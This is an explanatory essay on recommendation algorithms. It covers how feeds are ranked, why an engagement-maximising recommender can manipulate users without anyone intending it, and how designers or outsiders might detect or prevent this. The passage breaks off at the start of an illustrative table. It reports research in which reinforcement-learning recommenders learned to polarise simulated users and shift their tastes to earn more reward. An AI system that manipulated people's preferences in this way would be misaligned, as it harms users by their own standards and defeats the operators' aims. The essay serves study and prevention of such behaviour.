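# Preventing manipulation by recommendation algorithms whose workings are secret

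## What does a recommendation algorithm optimise, and which parts of it are secret?

A recommendation algorithm, or recommender, is software that decides which items a person sees on an online platform and in what order. Recommenders fill the feeds on Facebook and X, choose the next video on YouTube and TikTok, and arrange the products in online shops. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes recommenders from search engines and content moderation. Unlike a search engine, a recommender can suggest items without an explicit query. Moderation removes items that break a platform's rules, and the recommender chooses among the rest. Recommenders date back to the 1990s, and most still rely on patterns across users, such as which items tend to be liked by the same people.

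Companies tune their recommenders to increase quantities they can measure, such as time spent on the app. Critics worry that influencing users in ways they would object to may be an efficient way to do this, so a recommender could come to manipulate its users without anyone at the company intending it. Most companies keep the workings of their recommenders private, so outsiders can't easily check whether this happens.

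### From a request to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, published a large part of its code in March 2023, which gives the clearest view of a working system. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes what happened in that version when a user opened the "For You" feed.

The system began by gathering roughly 1,500 candidate posts. About half came from accounts the user followed, and the rest from accounts it linked to the user through shared communities and network connections. This first step already excluded most posts. *TwERC* (2023), a paper on Twitter's advertising recommender, describes filtering a pool that can contain billions of items down to a few thousand.

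Next, a small statistical model reduced the pool of posts. A large neural network then used several thousand pieces of information about the user, the author, the post and past activity to predict how likely the user was to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, click on the author's profile, watch the video or react negatively. The algorithm combined these probabilities into a weighted sum for each post and ranked the posts by that score.

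After scoring items, a platform usually re-ranks them. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on social media feeds and authenticity, describes this last stage as dealing with the relationships between items, while the earlier stages deal with each item separately. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) copies an industrial design for its simulation, in which re-ranking prevents one creator from taking up too much of the list and inserts advertisements. Platforms usually score the advertisements separately beforehand, combining the predicted response with the advertiser's bid.

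The platform logs what each user does with the feed. Engineers retrain the prediction model on these logs, so each new version learns from reactions to items that an earlier version picked.

### The scoring formula

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop that brought together people from seven large platforms and several research institutions. They report that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a linear combination of predictions, which is also the form that Twitter published:

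$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $k$, such as replying, and $w_k$ is a multiplier that the company chooses for that action. Twitter's 2023 multipliers included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Engineers call these multipliers "weights", a word they also use for the numbers that a neural network learns in training.

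Li and Gao distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can turn out right or wrong, from its multipliers, which are the company's judgement of how much one reaction is worth relative to another. The company can easily change the multipliers. X has changed its own, and in those it published in August 2026, a reply counted for 5.0.

Two invented posts show what such a change can do. Post A is a provocative opinion that is likely to draw replies. Post B is a holiday photo that many people would like and some would repost. The multipliers for reposts and likes stay at their 2023 values.

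| | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (opinion) | 4% | 2% | 10% | 0.610 | 0.270 |
| Post B (photograph) | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.435 | 0.350 |

Under the old multiplier, post A scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.61, which is higher than the photograph's score. Under the new multiplier it scores lower than the photograph, even though the forecasts and the user's tastes are the same in both columns.

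A full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms and context-dependent adjustments, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when scoring political posts. Twitter's formula also had a high multiplier for predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The Institute adds that platforms adjust these numbers frequently, and Twitter had already revised its published list once by the time the Institute wrote.

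How a ranking formula combines predicted reactions can matter as much as the multipliers it gives them. In a plain sum, any predicted reaction can substitute for any other at a fixed rate. At the 2023 values, 27 likes added as much to a post's score as one reply. Li and Gao rebuilt Twitter's ranking in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election and tested different scoring rules. Changing the multipliers did little to reduce the extra exposure that posts linking to low-credibility sites received, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until its predicted replies and quotations passed a threshold did reduce it. These results come from a simulation that treats every reply as a thoughtful response, though replies in angry threads may not be. They still give some reason to think that outsiders would learn rather little from a list of multipliers without the rule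 that combines them.

### Objectives and proxies

An objective is the quantity that a company builds or trains its recommender to make as large as possible. People use the word loosely, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels of objective. The highest is company-wide goals, such as daily active users or revenue. The second is teams' targets over six to twelve months, which they check against a holdout group of users who did not receive the new features. The third is the measure, often clicks or views, used to judge an individual change in an experiment of a week or two before launch. The lowest is the score in the formula above. A claim that a platform "maximises engagement" may be true at one level and false at another.

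An experiment at Facebook shows that a change can raise user activity in the short term but lower it in the long term. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more items viewed. After two years, they were less active than other users. The two-year result favoured keeping the quality terms, but a short launch test would probably have favoured dropping them.

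Platforms cannot directly measure whether their users are better off, so companies use measurable proxies. The most common is engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Surveys come closer to measuring whether users benefit. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual items, for example whether a post was worth their time, and several had trained models to predict the answers. One platform said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically around 0.2, which is weak.

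A company's choice of proxy depends partly on how it earns money. Stray and colleagues note that subscription services have to keep their subscribers, that online shops have gone furthest in optimising profit directly, and that advertising-funded services often run separate recommenders for content and advertisements, each with its own objective. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) observes that the companies and their internal ranking teams make this choice.

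*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026), a study in law and economics, lists fifteen objectives that may draw a platform away from a benchmark it calls independent advice, which is roughly what an adviser with no stake in the user's choice would recommend. Engagement, which gets most of the public attention, is one of the fifteen.

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Earning from third parties' transactions; earning from the platform's own offers; extracting surplus from users; sponsored recommendation; generating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
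| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the company's ecosystem; preserving the platform's position as gateway |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Some of these goals are benign, and a platform can pursue several at once. Two of them, persuasion for third parties and ideological influence, are attempts to change people's minds. Manipulation for either goal would be deliberate, which is a different problem from manipulation that nobody planned.

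In a companion paper, *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) show how small the visible difference between two objectives can be. They let a shop score each offer as $s = v - \alpha p$, where $v$ is its estimated value to the user, $p$ is its price, and $\alpha$ sets how much price counts. Suppose one kettle is worth 60 to a buyer and costs 40, while another is worth 50 and costs 20. With $\alpha = 0$, the first kettle ranks higher, scoring 60 against 50. With $\alpha = 1$, the shop ranks by what the buyer gains after paying, and the second ranks higher, scoring 30 against 20. A buyer who sees only the list would have trouble telling which rule produced it, and Franck and Peitz warn that the same recommendation practice can serve different purposes.

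### When influence counts as manipulation

Every recommender influences people, and users welcome much of that influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) characterise manipulative influence by four criteria: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. A diagram of causes and effects can show whether a recommender has such an incentive. If a path runs from the recommender's choices through the user's preferences to its reward, the recommender has an incentive to cause a preference shift, which is a change in what the user wants that results from what the recommender showed. A system may never act on an incentive if it has too little data or training. An untrained system that picks items at random could also manipulate someone by chance,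 without any incentive to do so.

Intent is meant to separate patterns from flukes. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if its behaviour makes sense as planning for how that effect serves an objective. They make no claim about machine minds. One possible test is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether it adapts to maintain its influence on people. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and some proposed measures require access to the system's internals. Intent alone would also be too broad a criterion for manipulation, since a program that orders mathematics exercises to help pupils learn is planning to change what they believe.

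Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It seems necessary for manipulation, because influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. But it is far from sufficient. Few users understand how a feed selects anything, so if covertness were enough, nearly every recommendation would count as manipulation.

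The remaining factor is harm, which Carroll and colleagues discuss in terms of whether the person would have been better off without the system's action. Harm can occur without manipulation, as when a dull film suggestion wastes someone's evening. Steering people can also have good results. Making people opt out of organ donation rather than opt in steers them through inertia, and many would call the result good. The comparison is also contestable, because "without the recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all, and who was harmed depends on which baseline is used.

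Together, these criteria give a workable definition of efficiency-driven manipulation. It is influence that a recommender repeatedly exerts on users' behaviour, beliefs or preferences because doing so raises the objective. Users have not knowingly agreed to it, it leaves them worse off by their own standards, and nobody at the company intended it. The definition requires repetition instead of intent because an observer can at least look for repetition. Judging harm by users' own standards follows a suggestion by Carroll and colleagues that platforms ask users beforehand how much time they want to spend, and ask them later whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues concede that this does not remove all value judgements, since a company may have good reasons to refuse some wishes.

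In one of their examples, a recommender that maximises engagement might steer people into a long video series because viewers who have already spent hours on it tend to continue, whether or not they are interested. This would meet all the conditions for manipulation if it happened across many viewers, who believed they had freely chosen to watch and said they regretted it when asked. A user who asks for more mathematics videos and gets them is also changed by the recommender, but consents to it.

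### What companies can keep secret

Applying that definition requires knowing what the recommender optimises and how. Most of this information is inside the company, in seven places.

| Part | What it contains | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Company goals, team targets, criteria for launching a change | Managers and ranking teams; the public gets general statements |
| Multipliers | The value of each predicted reaction in the score | Ranking engineers; at X, also the public |
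| Code | The programs that gather, score and re-rank items | Engineers; at X, the public for a large part |
| Trained model | The learned weights that turn information about a user into predictions | The engineers who build and run it |
| Training data | Logs of what users saw and did | Staff with data access; users can sometimes obtain their own records |
| Experiment results | Comparisons between versions of the recommender | Product teams and managers; outsiders when a company publishes or an employee leaks |
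| Internal research | Surveys and studies of effects on users | Research staff and managers; outsiders on the same terms as experiments |

Users see only their finished feeds, which differ from person to person. Regulators can sometimes see more. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, lets the European Commission demand internal information in confidence.

X chose to release code for its recommendation algorithm in 2023, but its disclosure was uneven. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* that the release included the code but not key parameters, the learned weights or the data. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the multipliers in an accompanying explanatory file. Carroll and colleagues considered the missing learned weights the most important component for auditing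 manipulation, because the code only describes how to build a predictor, while the learned weights determine what it predicts.

X released much more of its algorithm in August 2026. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported a codebase some 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one, with filters and multipliers included. X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so as not to help people evade them. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), selected outside researchers had early access and managed to train and run the scoring system themselves. That is a real check on the code, but a copy trained on other data would not make the same predictions as the model that serves X's users.

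Experiments and internal research reach the public more haphazardly. Cunningham and colleagues had to take part of their evidence from leaked Facebook documents. One document describes a 2018 trial of a partly chronological feed, in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the trial ended. Code would not have revealed that result, and it does not reveal the upper levels of an objective either. X's files show that a reply now counts for 5.0, down from 13.5, but a reader would need other kinds of documents to learn which company target the change served and what the tests before it showed.

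## Why would an algorithm that only pursues efficiency manipulate people?

An objective such as viewing time measures what users do, but not how they came to want it. An hour of viewing counts the same whether the recommender found videos that suit a person's tastes or changed those tastes. If changing people's tastes increases viewing more than catering to their existing ones, a recommender tuned for viewing time will tend to change them.

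### Two paths from a recommendation to its reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) presents the argument using a causal influence diagram, the kind of cause-and-effect diagram mentioned in the previous section. Its arrows lead from the system's decisions, through facts about the world, to its rewards.

In the simplest model, the recommender picks an item based on a record of the user's past clicks. The user's reaction updates the record, and the recommender's reward depends on the updated record. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this leaves out the user's mind. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click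 on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs to include the user's actual interests and opinions, which the recommender never observes. Because reading can change people's interests, the model also needs to show that recommendations can affect them.

Two paths now lead from a recommendation to a reward:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{reaction} \rightarrow \text{reward}$$

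$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{user's tastes} \rightarrow \text{later reactions} \rightarrow \text{later reward}$$

Designers want the recommender to get clicks by offering things people already like, but it also has an incentive to change what they like. It doesn't need to understand the user's mind to do this. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that recommenders usually don't model tastes explicitly, and a learning algorithm only has to find that some sequences of items lead to more clicks than others.

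An algorithm gains from gradually changing people's tastes only if some tastes bring it more reward than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why they might. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Users whose behaviour is predictable are also easier to serve. But Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper on manipulation that a recommender with little power over people may gain nothing by influencing them.

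### A worked example

Suppose a platform aims to maximize viewing time and can show a user either calm or outrage items. A calm item is watched for 10 minutes in every session. An outrage item is watched for only 8 minutes in the first session, because the user doesn't much like it, but it changes the user's taste and is watched for 14 minutes in each later session.

| Item shown | First session | Each later session | Total over 1 session | Total over 2 sessions | Total over 5 sessions |
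|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Outrage | 8 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 64 |

Calm yields $10n$ minutes over $n$ sessions and outrage yields $8 + 14(n-1)$. Calm is ahead after one session, by 10 minutes to 8, but outrage is ahead from the second session onwards and leads by 64 to 50 after five.

Algorithms that plan ahead often give future rewards less weight than present ones. Suppose each session counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before it, and the sessions continue indefinitely. Calm is worth $10/(1-\gamma)$ and outrage is worth $8 + 14\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Outrage is worth more whenever $\gamma$ is above one third, so even a system that discounts future rewards quite heavily would favour outrage in this example.

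The result depends on the invented numbers. If outrage produced 10 minutes in later sessions instead of 14, it would never catch up, and changing the user would lose 2 minutes.

### Planning, retraining and experiments

A recommender can arrive at the outrage strategy in three ways, and only one of them involves looking ahead.

The most direct reason is planning. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward, including rewards that arrive later. Its horizon is how far ahead it counts rewards. With a horizon of five sessions, the algorithm would accept losing 2 minutes in the first session for the gains in the other four. Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe growing interest in this method, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

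Repeated retraining can produce the same behaviour without any planning. Suppose a recommender only predicts how many minutes a user will spend on an item in the current session. It would show new users calm items, because they spend 10 minutes on those and only 8 on outrage items. But suppose a small group of new users gets outrage items for five sessions, perhaps because the platform was experimenting. Their logs contain one session of 8 minutes and four of 14, averaging 12.8. If the model can't distinguish new users from those whose tastes have already changed, it will learn to predict 12.8 minutes for outrage and 10 for calm. After retraining, the recommender will show outrage to everyone. A model with better information about each user would avoid this mistake for newcomers, but could still show outrage to the people whose tastes it had already changed.

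*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports a similar error in a very simple game. In each round, a program could cooperate with itself in the next round by giving up half a point to add a full point to the next round's score. A program that counts only the current round's points should never cooperate. But in three of five runs, a program using Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time even though it was set to ignore later rounds. It tended to repeat its moves, so it credited the points earned by cooperating in one round to cooperating again in the next.

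The remaining way is through a company's experiments, in which the company keeps whichever version raises the chosen metric. In the example above, a five-session test would select a version that shows outrage, and a one-session test would select one that shows calm. Neither version has to plan, because the company's comparison includes the later gains.

Krueger and colleagues tested an automated form of such selection called population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In the cooperation game, short-sighted programs almost never cooperated under ordinary training, but often did when large groups of them went through selection.

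The same researchers then built a toy news recommender, with 20 copies competing to predict clicks most accurately. Simulated users became more interested in a topic each time the recommender put it at the top, and they used the service more if they liked what they saw and less if they didn't. Over 20 trials, the competition made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The mix of users changed faster too, typically until only one type was left. So a recommender can improve its predictions by driving away the people it predicts badly, as well as by changing the ones who stay.

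Population-based training and product tests both keep whatever improves a metric, regardless of how it does so, although in a product test people compare a few versions and can reject one they dislike.

| Route | Where later gains enter | Needs reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | In the reward that the algorithm maximises | Yes, or another method that adds up future rewards |
| Retraining | In logs from users whose tastes have already changed | No |
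| Company experiments | In the metric that decides which version to keep | No |

A company that truthfully says it doesn't use reinforcement learning has ruled out only that its algorithm plans ahead to change users. The formula that X published, for instance, has no term for what the user will want next month. But retraining and experiments could still favour posts that change users.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why making recommenders as short-sighted as possible isn't always safest. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and makes slow influence worthwhile, but it also makes the recommender account for delayed losses. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow, so a far-sighted recommender may avoid it where a short-sighted one would always choose it.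 Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Facebook's experiment with weaker quality terms, which raised activity after a month but lowered it after two years, fits this pattern.

### What happened in simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would find the long path. Their simulated recommender offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned a reward for each click.

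There were five users. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. The "moderate left" user began at 30% for left-wing, 25% for centrist and 10% for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirrored them, and a centrist clicked on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of the rest. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research that found exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

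They trained a recommender by Q-learning and then ran it 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly offered left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly offered right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly offered left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on.

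The algorithm did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom it had no useful way of influencing. The pattern also appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say a recommender exploits its influence if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where articles couldn't change anyone's tastes. The middle phase fits this definition, because in that world there would be no reason to give a left-wing user a long run of articles with a one-in-ten chance of a click.

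The polarising strategy did not earn much more reward than a basic recommender that chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Yet when the researchers repeated the training, the algorithm kept arriving at the polarising strategy. The comparison is slightly flawed, because ten random articles would include about three from the opposing side and so polarise users a little by accident. Still, it suggests that a company could sometimes avoid manipulation with little loss of reward, but end up with it anyway because the objective doesn't penalise it.

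In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) designed rewards specifically to encourage the manipulation of simulated users' political beliefs, with one agent meant to polarise them and another to depolarise them. Sparr wanted to draw attention to how such methods might be used in future, and did not claim to prove that anyone is using them or that they would work with current technology. Such manipulation would be deliberate, not a result of pursuing efficiency, but someone who saw only a feed that polarised its users might not be able to tell which kind it was.

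In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues used a different model of how people change. Each simulated user's taste was a point on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Around 80 and 270 degrees, they also chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one place on the circle. A short-sighted recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. The recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for the short-sighted one.

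These simulations show that an algorithm that only pursues efficiency can manipulate people, but not that deployed recommenders do. The researchers designed each simulation so that users could be changed and changing them could increase the recommender's reward. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real settings may differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted, with only three sources and users whom nothing else influences.

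*SimUSER* (2025), which uses language models to imitate users, offers a little evidence about whether exposure changes tastes when nobody writes that rule into the simulation. Fifty simulated users browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror, and rated 500 randomly selected films as they browsed. Over time, they tended to rate action and horror higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and very different genres lower. However, language models learn from human writing, so this may only show that they can reproduce a familiar idea about human behaviour.

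### Evidence from real users

Direct tests on real people are much harder, because researchers need the cooperation of a platform that the results could embarrass. One recent experiment is relevant to the retraining route. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms that was meant to encourage people to go to bed.

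For about a week in spring 2022, the platform made a random tenth of its users more likely to see a video of a celebrity telling them it was time to sleep. It boosted these videos only between 1 and 5 a.m., and stopped once a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

The campaign backfired. During that week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. The users' feeds had changed too. For example, the share of videos about games was nearly 4% higher than in the control group, and the share about books was over 2% lower.

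Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched. The reminders produced new data on how these users responded to celebrities, and the recommender then showed them more celebrity videos and related entertainment. The researchers infer this from changes in the feeds and in viewing. They couldn't see everything inside the system, and the platform didn't tell them how large the boost was.

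If Luo and colleagues are right, a recommender on a real platform learned from an intervention meant to reduce late-night viewing and ended up increasing it, though nobody planned this. But they believe the recommender discovered tastes people already had, and their experiment doesn't show that it created new ones. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, which could mean that the feed suited them better or that they had changed. The usage figures don't show whether people regretted staying up. The experiment supports the claim that retraining can raise engagement in unplanned ways, but it doesn't settle whether the recommender manipulated people in this case.

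### How designers could remove the incentive

Carroll and colleagues (2023) distinguish removing the incentive to manipulate users from hiding it. A designer can remove it by limiting what the recommender can do, or by changing the objective so that influencing users no longer increases the recommender's reward. Hiding it means training the recommender as though its choices had no effect on users. Short-sighted training is one way to do this, but Krueger and colleagues show how easily it can fail once a company adds a selection process.

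Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had made. The technique worked well in their simplest tests, including the cooperation game, but not in the news recommender.

Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that companies estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before they deploy it. A company would first train a model to infer each user's current tastes from logs of what users saw and chose, using an assumption about how tastes lead to choices. It could then run the new recommender on simulated users, predict their choices, use those choices to predict their next tastes, and repeat. Doing this for each candidate recommender would forecast how it would change users' tastes.

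In a simulation, a model trained on 7,500 sequences of ten interactions inferred users' tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules. A company couldn't repeat that check with real users, because nobody can observe their tastes directly. It could only check whether the model predicts their choices.

The next step is to penalise unwanted shifts. Carroll and colleagues did this by judging every recommendation from three points of view:

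$$\text{score} = r(u_t) + \nu_1 \, r(u_0) + \nu_2 \, r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $r$ is the value of the chosen item to someone with the given tastes. The user's current tastes are $u_t$, their initial tastes are $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ are the tastes they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random. The multipliers $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set how much the last two terms count. An item that appeals to the user only because the recommender has changed their tastes will score well on the first term and badly on the other two.

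In the calm and outrage example, suppose that users' tastes wouldn't change under a random recommender, and that all three terms count equally. Over five sessions, outrage scores 64 minutes by users' current tastes, but only 40 by their original tastes and 40 by their tastes under the random recommender, for a total of 144. Calm scores 50 on each, for a total of 150, so it now ranks higher.

But the margin is narrow. If outrage produced 15 minutes in later sessions instead of 14, it would overtake calm again from the eighth session. A recommender penalized for changing people will still do it when the gain outweighs the penalty.

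The penalty made a large difference in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. In the table below, higher numbers are better, and the sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By starting tastes | By tastes under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
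| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise these sums, so it isn't surprising that theirs are the highest. The loss of engagement is a more useful finding. The far-sighted recommender lost about 30%, falling from 7.49 to 5.28, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company whose income depends on engagement would have a strong reason to refuse such a penalty.

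These figures also assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the recommenders on their estimated model of users instead, the penalised version still scored much higher, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The estimated model ranked the two correctly, but it put the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

A stricter approach is to set a limit that no gain in engagement can override. A company could define a trusted range of changes in users, such as those that would happen under a random recommender, and refuse to deploy anything that takes users outside it. This would rule out the outrage strategy, but also a lot of harmless recommendations. When Carroll and colleagues examined a strict version of this rule in 2024, doing nothing was the only acceptable policy in most of their examples.

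### Which changes are bad?

People's tastes change all the time, and they often welcome the change. Suppose the item that gets 8 minutes at first and 14 later is opera instead of outrage. The arithmetic and the recommender's incentive are the same, but many users would be grateful. A causal diagram doesn't show whether a change is good or bad.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that the difference depends on people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. A film is a guilty pleasure, for example, when someone enjoys it but wishes they didn't. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them.

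Ashton and Franklin think it is right to penalise a recommender for causing the wrong kind of shift in a user's preferences, but they object to using random recommendations to decide which shifts are natural. A user who wants to develop a taste for opera is unlikely to do so from a random feed, so a recommender that helped would be penalised. Meanwhile, a change that random videos would also have caused counts as safe, even if the user would hate it.

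Ashton and Franklin propose asking for consent instead. If a recommender could predict how an item would change someone, it could ask first, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. It could also show users the tastes it had inferred, so that someone could say a week of 1970s musicals was an anomaly. This still depends on predicting preference shifts accurately, the problem Carroll and colleagues were trying to solve. Ashton and Franklin also accept that a recommender might learn to obtain people's consent by changing their meta-preferences. They expect this to be harder than changing ordinary preferences, because meta-preferences are more stable, but nobody knows how much harder.

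Carroll and colleagues looked for a general standard in 2024. One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. They compared eight ways of deciding whose wishes should count and found problems with all of them.

| Judge the system by | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's wishes at each moment | Rewards turning Bob into someone who is easier to please |
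| The user's wishes at the end | Ignores any objections Bob had beforehand |
| The user's wishes at the start | Can trap people in old preferences |
| The wishes the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| The user's wishes at each moment, with no departure from that natural course | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| Immediate reactions only | Can still reward clickbait |
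| One set of wishes chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set of wishes the user might have, all of which must prefer the system to its absence | Often allows only inaction |

The definition of manipulation in the previous section relies on users' own standards, so it has the same difficulty whenever those standards change along with their tastes. If Bob is content as a conspiracy theorist, asking him afterwards won't settle whether he was harmed. But someone who didn't want to watch videos until three in the morning, did so night after night, and later regretted it objects both before and after. Carroll and colleagues point out that people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose wishes count. A company could likewise start with the changes its users object to both before and after.

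## Does secrecy leave prevention to guesswork?

A company can look for such changes in its own logs and experiments. Regulators, researchers and users mostly can't, and a common argument holds that this leaves them guessing about both the problem and the cure. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To prevent efficiency-driven manipulation, people need to know whether the recommender's objective rewards it.
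2. Outsiders see the recommendations but not the objective.
3. The same recommendations fit many different objectives.
4. Therefore outsiders can't tell whether a recommender has this fault, or whether a repair has removed it.

### Where the argument comes from

In *The Black Box Society*, a book about secrecy in finance and internet companies, law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) asks whether search rankings reflect a company's honest judgement of quality or its commercial interests. He answers, "It's anyone's guess, as long as the algorithms involved are kept secret." He thinks the same is true of Facebook's feed and Twitter's trending topics.

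Pasquale uses "black box" to mean a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they can't. Companies keep these systems secret through technical barriers such as passwords, legal duties of silence, and obfuscation, such as answering a request for information with 30 million pages. He calls the result opacity and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility", meaning that outsiders could understand the system if these obstacles were removed.

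Pasquale worries mainly about companies favouring themselves, which someone inside the company presumably knows about. *Spilling the Recommended Beans*, an AI Futures blog post that applies his remark to recommenders, also covers unplanned harm, such as the harm to teenagers' body image that leaked research attributed to Instagram. The post concludes that companies should have to disclose what their recommenders optimise for.

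The case for unplanned manipulation is more developed in a short paper by machine learning researchers. Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017), in *Unknowable Manipulators*, argue that an algorithm with detailed data on users, quick feedback on their reactions and the capacity for complex strategies could learn to manipulate people without the operator intending it. They compare it to a program that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. They also distinguish three orders of manipulation, using a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks:

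- **First order:** the approach is direct and its aim is obvious. The owner asks customers to buy another drink.
- **Second order:** the approach is indirect but its aim is still obvious. The owner puts up advertisements showing people enjoying their drinks.
- **Third order:** the approach is indirect and customers don't see how it works. The owner hands out free snacks that are heavily salted.

An algorithm selling energy drinks might show students content that keeps them awake, because tired people buy more energy drinks. Albanie and colleagues offer this as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it. In their real example, from the 2016 US election, people at companies found by trial and error that fake political news attracted clicks, so the companies produced as much of it as they could.

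Someone who compared a bar's drink sales on nights with and without free peanuts would learn a good deal about the peanuts' effect, without asking the owner what they were for. The guesswork argument is appealing because a newcomer who sees only the bowl can't tell whether the owner is being generous.

### Four items and three objectives

Premise 3 is easy to illustrate. Suppose a platform has three items, A, B and C, and later adds a fourth, D.

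| Item | Users who click when they see it | Minutes that those who click stay | Average minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6 | 1.80 |
| B | 20% | 4 | 0.80 |
| C | 10% | 2 | 0.20 |
| D | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |

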